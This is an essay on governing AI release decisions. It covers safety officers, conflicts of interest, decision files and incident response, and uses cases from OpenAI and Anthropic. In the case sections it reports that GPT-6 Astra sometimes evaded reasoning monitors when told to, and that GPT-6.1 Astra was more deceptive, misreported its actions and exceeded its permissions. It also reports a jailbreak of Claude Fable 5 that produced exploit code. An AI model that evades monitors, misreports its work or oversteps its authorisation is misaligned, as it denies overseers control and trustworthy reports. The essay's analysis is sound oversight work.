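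The Qualified Person must ensure that the manufacturer made and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's terms of approval require. The Qualified Person then certifies this in a register, which the manufacturer must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. Member states may allow a Qualified Person to be suspended as soon as the authorities open proceedings for neglect of these duties.

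If an AI developer adopted this model, a named person would have to sign for every release. Anthropic can launch a model between Risk Reports without an approval procedure as specific as the one for the reports, and this requirement would fill that gap. At OpenAI, the register would have shown anyone entitled to inspect it who decided to slow down Astra, which was TNW's question. The developer would have to define what counts as a new batch, and the definition should include changes that loosen the filters on an old model as well as new models.

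The educational requirement would be harder to copy. Universities have taught pharmacy for centuries, whereas methods of testing AI models can become outdated within a year. A fixed list of degrees might exclude some of the best candidates and admit people who had never tested a model. Practical experience is a better requirement, perhaps with an examination by outside experts on a past case with ambiguous test results.

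An RSO's certificate would also mean something different from a Qualified Person's. A Qualified Person checks a batch against a specification that public authorities have already approved, and does not reassess whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects. An RSO has no such specification and must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A personal signature would show who made that judgement, but would not make it as reliable as a laboratory check. Until developers or regulators agree on firmer standards, the officer should certify separately that the company followed its procedure and that, in the officer's own opinion, the evidence supports the release.

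Suspension would be the largest change, because it needs an authority outside the company. A developer could approximate it by letting a committee of outside directors suspend an officer while it investigates a serious complaint, provided that the officer's deputy takes over rather than a temporary replacement chosen by the chief executive.

### Appointment and term

A chief executive who appoints the safety officer is likely to choose someone he trusts and will listen to, but he may also choose someone who rarely disagrees with him. An independent body is less likely to make that mistake but may know too little about the work to recognise a good candidate. A sensible compromise is to have the chief executive nominate a candidate and an independent body approve the choice. Britain goes further for its senior bankers, who need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts.

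Anthropic has a precedent for this compromise. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic could also require its approval for the choice of RSO. The board's nominating and corporate governance committee would be a poor substitute for the Trust. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules to put the chief executive's sister, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

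A fixed term protects an officer only if the company cannot easily cut it short or use renewal as a reward. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time, so it can drop a troublesome member by waiting for the term to end. With a single, non-renewable term of three or four years, an officer would serve through many releases and would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. However, the company would lose good officers when their terms ended, and an officer's knowledge of the field might become outdated before then. Regular training and access to outside experts would help keep that knowledge current.

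### Dismissal and the bank's head of risk

Under Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36/EU), a bank may not remove its head of risk without the prior approval of its "management body in its supervisory function". In countries where banks have two boards, such as Germany, this is the supervisory board, which oversees the executives; in a bank with one board, it is that board in its oversight role.

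A chief executive who wants to replace the head of risk must therefore first persuade the people who supervise him. The head of risk can go to them directly, so they need not rely on the chief executive's account. The directive also requires the risk function to be independent of the business it monitors and to have sufficient authority and resources. Without the requirement for authority and resources, an executive could leave the head of risk in place and take away the staff.

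At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee would be better suited to give this approval, since both its members in October 2026 came from outside the company's management. The full board would be unsuitable because Dario Amodei sits on it and his sister chairs it. OpenAI's equivalent would be the Safety and Security Committee. If the rule had covered the head of preparedness, OpenAI would have had to explain the changes involving Madry and Scandinaro to that committee before making them. The committee might still have approved both changes, but it could first have asked each man whether he had been overruled on a safety question.

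OpenAI's record also shows why a developer should define removal broadly. A company can reassign an officer, divide the work among other people or give the officer a more senior title with fewer duties. The rule should require approval for any such change that takes away a substantial part of the officer's powers.

The directive does not list acceptable grounds for removing a head of risk. An AI developer could specify some, such as incapacity, misconduct and persistent failure to do the job, and state that refusing to approve a release is not a ground for removal. This would not be enough, because a chief executive can describe a refusal as poor performance. The chief executive should therefore have to give reasons in writing, and the committee should hear the officer before it decides.

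Making these officers hard to remove also protects those who are bad at the job, and an officer who exaggerates every danger can keep useful models from the public for months. The committee should be able to dismiss an officer for poor judgement, but based on a series of decisions rather than the one that has just cost the company money. Even then, the bank rule protects officers only if directors are willing to refuse the chief executive.

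### A deputy

Anthropic's procedure requires the RSO to approve every Risk Report, so the RSO's illness or sudden resignation could halt the process. The company would then be under pressure to fill the post quickly, which would make it harder to find someone independent. It could avoid this by having a deputy ready who is chosen and protected in the same way as the RSO and already knows the models under assessment.

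OpenAI allows its chief executive to designate someone else to decide on releases. This lets decisions continue when he is away, but a substitute who owes the role entirely to him is not an independent check. The chief executive should not be able to pick a deputy for an officer like the RSO case by case. If both the officer and the deputy are unavailable, new releases should wait, but any senior safety engineer on duty should be able to restrict or withdraw a model that is already causing harm.

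## Finding and limiting conflicts of interest

An officer whom the chief executive cannot easily dismiss may still have personal reasons to want a launch. A conflict of interest exists when someone's own interests could pull against the judgement they owe to others, whether or not they give way, and it does not imply dishonesty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that conflicts often lead to unintentional bias, which is hardest to avoid when the right answer is unclear. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely conclude that the company's drug is best for the patient. An officer who wants a launch may be biased in much the same way when interpreting ambiguous test results.

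### Four sources of conflict

An officer who owns company shares loses money if delaying a release lowers the share price, and after an incident has a reason to call it minor or disclose it later. The temptation is greatest when a payment depends on a date. Anthropic gave its top executives share awards in 2026 that depend partly on its stock market registration taking effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Executives with such awards would prefer bad news to come out after the registration, though this is not evidence that any of them has acted on that preference.

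An officer may also report to the person whose product she is judging, as OpenAI's safety staff do. Because her boss influences her career, she may learn to read borderline results in the product's favor. If the model then causes harm, she has to tell her boss that his team was responsible.

Holding two jobs can create a conflict of interest even for someone who has no shares and no boss. Jared Kaplan, for example, was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its RSO. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Kaplan as overseeing the development of the company's foundational models alongside other technical leaders. Someone who helps plan a model and then decides whether it is safe has to reject their own work to refuse its release. They may also have stopped noticing a weakness they grew used to over months. If the model later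 does harm, declaring an incident could show that they were wrong to approve it.

Personal ties make it painful to refuse or investigate someone. Dario Amodei approves Anthropic's Risk Reports, and his sister chairs the board that receives them. If an incident reflected badly on him, she would normally chair the board's discussion of it. The seven founders are also close. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and some of them met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic requires complaints about the RSO to reach at least one director, but the rule does not exclude the Amodeis, so a complaint about one founder could go to another. Anthropic has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

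Some conflicts of interest favour delaying a release. An officer hired from a rival may still own shares in that rival, which could gain value if the new employer held back a model. Someone who has built a reputation by warning about AI may find it embarrassing to approve a powerful system. A developer that checked only whether its officers owned its own shares would miss both conflicts.

Anthropic has acknowledged that cost can distort judgements about danger. Under its old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. GovAI explains that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The rewrite made admitting a danger less expensive, but the officers who make the judgement still own shares in the company.

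### What a delay costs the officer

If an officer holds shares worth $100 million and a delay lowers the company's value by 2 per cent, she loses $2 million on paper. A fall of that size is plausible, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue. The officer's loss equals about 3.6 years of the salary OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, which was exactly $555,000 a year according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*.

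A founder can have far more at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus puts Dario Amodei's holding at 245.3 million shares, including some options, now more than Kaplan's. At $17.66 a share, the price Financial Express uses to value the executives' awards at the end of 2025, Kaplan's 242.4 million shares would be worth about $4.3 billion, and a 2 per cent fall would cost him about $86 million. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so only about $17 million of that loss would be his own, though a donor may care just as much about the amount the charity receives.

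Deferred pay can reverse the officer's financial incentive. If she cannot sell her $100 million of shares for several years, a temporary fall in their price during a delay costs her nothing, provided the price recovers once the model is out. She also remains exposed to any harm that emerges after the launch. Suppose releasing the model now creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and a delay would remove this danger. If she can sell after one year, releasing the model costs her an expected $1 million and delaying it costs $2 million, so her financial interest favours release. If she must wait five years, the chance of a disaster rises to 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵) and the expected loss from releasing rises to $4.9 million, so her financial interest favours delay.

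Ordinary vesting schedules defer less than this. The share awards the Amodeis received in 2025 vest quarterly, and vesting does not by itself stop an executive from selling the shares immediately. To get the five-year effect, a developer would need a rule on how long officers must keep their shares.

With a fixed salary and no shares, the officer loses nothing when the share price falls, but she could still lose her job. If the delay gave her a 50 per cent chance of being dismissed and going a year without work, her expected loss on a $555,000 salary would be $277,500, about a seventh of the shareholder's loss. Financial Express reports that Anthropic already pays the chair of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a fixed annual fee. Its outside directors will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year. A 2 per cent fall in the share price would reduce one year's stock award by only $6,500,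 though a director who kept the awards would have more at stake each year.

A blind trust is an arrangement in which a trustee manages someone's assets without telling them what it buys or sells. Putting company shares into one does not reduce the conflict until the trustee sells them, because the officer knows what she put in. If 5 per cent of the $100 million then remains in the company, the 2 per cent fall costs her $100,000. Anthropic's founders have a reason to avoid this remedy because, according to The Straits Times, a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the entity through which the founders vote.

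### A stricter test for outsiders

Anthropic has written a demanding conflict test, but only for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. Its example of a bad choice is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

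The policy sets no such test for the chief executive and the RSO, who approve the reports. Dario Amodei would fail it on both counts, and Kaplan would fail it because of his shares.

Anthropic could fairly answer that managers and reviewers do different jobs. Few people would expect a founder to own none of the company, and outside review exists partly to supply the independence that managers lack. But this answer holds only when a review takes place, and Anthropic has to commission one only when a report on its most capable models is heavily redacted or when the trust asks. GovAI, writing about the February 2026 version of the policy, concluded that for now the company would in effect be "grading its own homework".

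Because Anthropic already requires approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), it could apply the reviewers' financial and personal tests to the RSO alone, without asking the chief executive to sell anything. The chief executive would keep a founder's stake in the company, but the release would also need approval from someone with no stake.

### The case for officers with a stake

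Insiders know the models best, and those who own shares may lose the most money if a model causes a disaster. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Such an incident could leave the founders' shares worthless. An officer without shares loses little from a needless delay, and may ask for one too readily.

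How well this protects the public depends on who suffers the harm. The officer with $100 million in shares loses $2 million by delaying and $100 million if a disaster destroys the company. If she considered only her own money, she would delay whenever she put the chance of disaster above 2 per cent. But if the disaster would also cost outsiders nine times as much as it cost the owners, a delay would be worthwhile for everyone combined once the chance exceeded 0.2 per cent, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. Between 0.2 and 2 per cent, the officer gains from a release that does more harm than good.

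Shareholders can normally lose no more than they have invested, while the harm to others has no such limit. If the damages are too large to insure, the company may also be unable to pay the people it has harmed. An officer's stake is therefore a better safeguard against dangers that would quickly ruin the company than against those that would appear years later or fall mainly on strangers. It is a poor safeguard after an incident, when the officer may lose more by disclosing the harm than by concealing it. The company can still use the knowledge of insiders who own shares by having them advise an officer who owns none.

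### Evidence from banks

Banks offer evidence on whether it helps to give a risk officer power and independence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to build an index of how much importance each bank attached to managing risk and how well its board oversaw it. They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, the danger of very large losses, measured by its average share-price loss on its worst 5 per cent of trading days each year.

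Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A smaller share of their loans went bad, and their profits and stock returns were better. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks.

The link might not be causal, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and choose stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next eleven years, which suggests that banks' attitudes to risk change slowly. But their further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. A strong risk officer probably helps,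 but the study cannot show exactly how much.

The index measures risk officers' power and independence, but not what they own. It therefore supports moving safety officers out of the business they judge, but offers little evidence on whether they should hold shares. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the pay going to the top five executives. A poorly paid safety officer may be a weak one, so a developer that takes away an officer's shares should raise the officer's salary to match.

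Investors may not press for any of this. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their index of bank risk management and share returns in ordinary years. Banks with stronger risk management had better share returns only during the crisis.

### Whether disclosure works

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the person declare it, which costs little money and leaves everyone in their job. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure appears throughout conflict-of-interest policies, however much they otherwise differ.

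Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In this line of experiments, advisers helped other people estimate an amount, such as the value of the coins in a jar, and earned more when those people guessed too high. When this arrangement was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Having given a warning, advisers may have felt morally freer to mislead. They may also have raised their figures to make up for the discount they expected. The same researchers examined both explanations in later experiments, reported in 2011.

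Other researchers have found that disclosing conflicts of interest can reduce bias, and Cain and Banker review three such studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when people learned how good the advice had been and advisers could gain a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

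Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told their advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, yet many gave figures outside it, which they must have known were false. Cain is defending experiments he helped to design, but Church and Kuang concede a similar point about their own work. In their experiment, a bad adviser was always penalized if the investor chose to punish, whereas outside a laboratory it is often hard to tell bias from bad luck. Reputation may not solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* they warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

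The answer to this dispute depends on whether others can tell a biased judgement from an honest mistake. When an RSO interprets ambiguous results, as in the invented case of Heron, several conclusions are defensible. The board may never learn which was right, because even a dangerous model may cause no disaster. These conditions are closer to those in the original experiments than in the later ones, so telling readers of a Risk Report that its signatories own shares would probably do little to reduce bias. Disclosure should work better for claims that an outsider can check, such as that staff ran every test the report describes.

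### The data protection officer

European law already protects one kind of compliance officer from some of these conflicts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on handling personal data and monitors whether the organisation obeys the rules. Article 38 forbids the organisation to tell the officer how to do these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation must supply the necessary resources. The officer may have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that these do not create a conflict of interests.

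The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this last requirement in February 2023, in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a German semiconductor company. The company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer, and he sued. The court held that a conflict may exist if an officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, and left national courts to apply this test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the company in June 2023, finding that the two posts were typically incompatible.

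German law also requires a serious reason for removing such an officer, even when the removal has nothing to do with the officer's work. The Court of Justice accepted this stronger protection, provided that it does not undermine the regulation's aims, for instance by keeping in post someone who cannot act independently because of a conflict of interest. A developer that makes its safety officer hard to dismiss needs the same exception for officers with such a conflict.

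A developer could adapt the X-FAB test by asking whether its safety officer also decides which models to build and how to build them. Kaplan's two jobs would probably fail this test, since a chief science officer who oversees model development makes those decisions. The RSO's power to approve releases is harder to classify, because data protection officers only advise and monitor, while an RSO helps decide whether to release a model. An officer who can only block a release does not set the model's purpose, but one who negotiates the launch plan with the product team comes much closer to doing so.

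Article 38 covers the officer's tasks and reporting line but does not expressly mention shares or relatives. Anthropic's test for reviewers covers both, so a developer could combine the two rules. Neither covers close friendship, which is hard to define but may matter a great deal in a company founded by friends.

### Choosing a remedy

Disclosure is most useful for finding conflicts. Everyone who approves releases or declares incidents should list their shares and unvested awards in the company and its rivals, the dates on which awards vest, any other jobs, and any relatives or close friends at the company. They should do this before appointment, once a year, and before any major decision. The company can check much of each list against its own records. A committee of outside directors should receive the lists and decide what to do, because a chief executive should not judge whether his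 own interest matters.

Recusal, which means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest in its outcome, suits conflicts that arise rarely. If a release depends on a contract with a firm that the RSO's husband runs, she can leave that decision to her deputy. But shares in the company create a conflict at every launch, and an officer who stood aside each time would never decide a release. At a company that pays its senior staff in shares, the substitute would probably have the same conflict. Recusal therefore works only if the company already has a deputy who is free of the same interest and does not depend on the person standing aside.

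Pay rules address financial conflicts of interest but not other kinds. A fixed salary does not make it easier to refuse a brother's request, and a scientist who has sold all his shares may still be biased by pride in his model. Pay rules also make recruitment harder, because good candidates can earn equity elsewhere.

Separating the roles removes the conflicts that come from a second job or an awkward reporting line, and the research on banks gives it some support. OpenAI took a limited step of this kind in 2024, when Altman left its Safety and Security Committee. Separation is more disruptive than the other remedies because someone has to give up a job or move to a different part of the company. It also doesn't address conflicts from owning shares, so an officer who can approve or block a release still needs a fixed salary.

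## Taking and recording a release decision

An officer with a fixed salary and no shares can still make a bad decision, and nobody will be able to show that it was bad unless someone wrote down the reasons at the time. The outcome is a poor guide, because a company may carelessly release a dangerous model without causing harm, or take care and still meet a danger that no available test would have found. Memories are unreliable too, since after a disaster many people will remember having had doubts. To judge the decision fairly, outsiders need a record of what the officer knew before the launch.

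### What a decision file should hold

A decision file contains the papers the officer had when deciding, the decision and the reasons for it. It should start with the evidence: the tests staff ran, the pass mark for each and the date they set it, the results, and any tests they skipped. For each result, the file should record the version of the model tested and the safeguards in place. Some of OpenAI's published hacking scores for GPT-6 Astra, for example, come from a version for approved security specialists, not the more restricted one that ordinary customers get.

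The company must also keep these papers unchanged, because it may later revise what it has published. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several revisions. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On September 22, it corrected health-related scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted. Logging such revisions is good practice, but whoever approved the release could not have relied on revisions made afterward.

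The file should record objections in the objector's own words, with the officer's answer beside them, because an objection tends to lose its force when someone else summarises it. It should also describe at least one realistic alternative, such as a month's delay or a release without the riskiest features, and explain why the officer rejected it. It should include the officer's latest declaration of interests, so that a reader can see whether a share award depended on the launch date.

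One named person, or two where the rules require two, should sign and date the decision and list the papers they read. A record that attributes the decision only to the company is not enough.

Finally, the file should state what would make the company reverse its decision, who will watch for it and how quickly they must act. For Heron, the invented model with an inconclusive biology trial, the company might commit to running a larger trial within 60 days. If volunteers using Heron completed a fifth more of the work than volunteers without it, a named engineer would switch off its biology answers that day. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone could check later whether the company had kept to them.

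Company lawyers may resist keeping such a file, because a written objection could become evidence in a lawsuit. Staff who know this may soften what they write, or object only in conversation. But without a record, a careful company can't show that it took an objection seriously and had good reasons to go ahead. As a reasonable compromise, the company secretary could hold the full file, and the company could publish a summary that leaves out the objectors' names and any details that would help an attacker.

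### System cards and Risk Reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It corresponds to the evidence in a decision file, and can report bad results openly. Anthropic's Risk Reports also give reasons, and the copies that go to the board and the trust come closest to a decision file because they come with staff comments.

OpenAI has promised to record why it accepts a model's remaining risk, but outsiders will benefit from that record only if they can eventually read it. Neither a system card nor a Risk Report is designed to show which options the officers rejected or what they personally stood to gain.

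### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security controls.

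By September 1 OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra*. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective barrier and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI then rated the model Critical.

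The evidence that the safeguards worked was less complete. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. Another test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI cautioned in its September 9 revisions that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

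OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access to the most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Two days earlier, OpenAI had listed monitoring of this reasoning among Astra's safeguards without mentioning that it worked less well than it had for Sol.

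These statements are consistent, because Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to and broke safety rules less often than Sol. But outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on monitoring, or whether whoever made it knew about the decline when they judged the safeguards sufficient. Forkast reported that researchers had publicly raised concerns about the decline, but that doesn't show whether anyone objected before the release.

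Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice president, briefed reporters on Astra's abilities on September 1. The briefing does not show that she made the decision, and OpenAI does not say in its announcements whether Altman or a designate made it. The table compares the posts of August 7, September 1 and September 3 with the contents of a decision file.

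| A decision file should hold | OpenAI's three posts on Astra |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Selected results, including the decline in monitoring |
| Dissent | None mentioned |
| Options rejected | None described |
| Interests declared | None |
| Name of the decider | "We" |
| Conditions for reversal | A general willingness to slow down, with no specific trigger |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission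 and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, publicly explained the decision by saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The quoted remarks include no scores or pass mark. Jain may have made the decision as Altman's designate, recommended it to him, or only announced it.

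OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away, which is better evidence of an effective review than the release of GPT-6 Astra. It did so just before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But the company was under scrutiny for security breaches by its experimental models, so releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually damaging.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped, but according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI wrote on November 18 that it had postponed GPT-6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria. A written record from September would show whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or planned to repair it. If the record also listed the tests that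 a repaired version had to pass, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 had met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the United States government imposed export controls on both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. That confirmation does not identify the person who approved it.

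The government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. Extending the suspension to everyone was therefore the company's decision about how to comply with the order, and Anthropic does not name the person who made it.

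The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

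Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the same models. The government's case is harder to assess. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials relied on anything beyond Amazon's report. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this finding suggests that the original release was defensible.

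Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. But there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before anyone restricted the model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. If a decision file set the score that would trigger a suspension, the company and the government could at least base their arguments on the same facts.

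### GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They cited security, and a source told Axios that the model's abilities were comparable to those of Mythos. On June 24, Altman discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Information reported that Altman told employees the same day that a limited release was the best way to reach a wide one quickly.

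About 20 organisations received the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after tests by CAISI. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official cited President Trump's June 2 order, which bars mandatory licensing of new models, and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported approval, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's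 approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9.

OpenAI formally made the decision, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a rival's newest models off the market and had good reason to treat a request as more than advice. Axios' source said that OpenAI had begun cooperating before the department acted, so fear of the same treatment may not fully explain the decision. The ambiguity suits both sides, because the government can say that it never restricted the model, while OpenAI can say that it only did as the government asked.

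Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A decision file should list such changes and, for each one that officials requested, record who asked for it, what legal power they claimed, and what the company would otherwise have done.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kevin Roose reported this in the *New York Times* in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed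 it beforehand.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. According to the book, Altman also told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

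Toner could check Altman's claim because approvals were recorded in writing. The Indian test left no such record, and a director who does not know about a release cannot ask for its file. A developer can prevent this by configuring its computers to block access to a model from outside the company until someone enters the reference number of a signed file. The rule should cover small trials, since staff may not think of a trial as a release.

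### Signs that the decision came before the review

A launch date set before the tests is the easiest sign to find that a review was run to fit the timetable, but it proves little by itself. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-6.1 for October and still withheld it. A better sign is whether the timetable left enough time to repair the model and test it again if it failed. Altman told staff in June that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a couple of weeks after the preview, and OpenAI did so after 13 days. The review may have been run to fit the timetable, or it may have found only problems that engineers could fix quickly. Dated drafts of the test results and a list of the changes they prompted would help show which happened.

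Late changes to a threshold are more suspicious, especially if staff make them after seeing the scores. A file should therefore date every change to a standard and show what the person who made it already knew about the results. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on August 7 and September 1, so there is no sign that it moved that threshold to suit Astra, although it was still deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed.

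A long run of release files with no recorded dissent is worrying, even though a single one is unremarkable. Suppose ten people review each model and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to its release. The chance that nobody objects is 60 per cent for one launch (0.95¹⁰) but only 0.6 per cent for ten launches in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰). Real reviewers influence one another, so unanimity is more common than this suggests. Still, a director who sees ten consecutive files without an objection should ask the reviewers privately whether they raised any concerns that were left out of the files.

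## Taking decisions during an incident

During an incident, an officer may have only minutes to decide, and she may have approved the system causing the harm. A developer therefore needs to settle beforehand who can act alone and who decides what to tell victims and the public.

### Who should hold each power

Responding to an incident involves seven steps, which overlap in practice. The company detects that something is wrong, declares an incident, contains the system, preserves the evidence, notifies victims and authorities, publishes an account and restarts the work. The priority shifts from speed to independence as the response proceeds, so one person should not control every step. The table shows one workable way to divide control.

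| Step | Who should decide | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring staff, or any employee who notices something | A direct line to security staff outside the team running the system |
| Declare | The responder on call | The team running the system cannot cancel the declaration |
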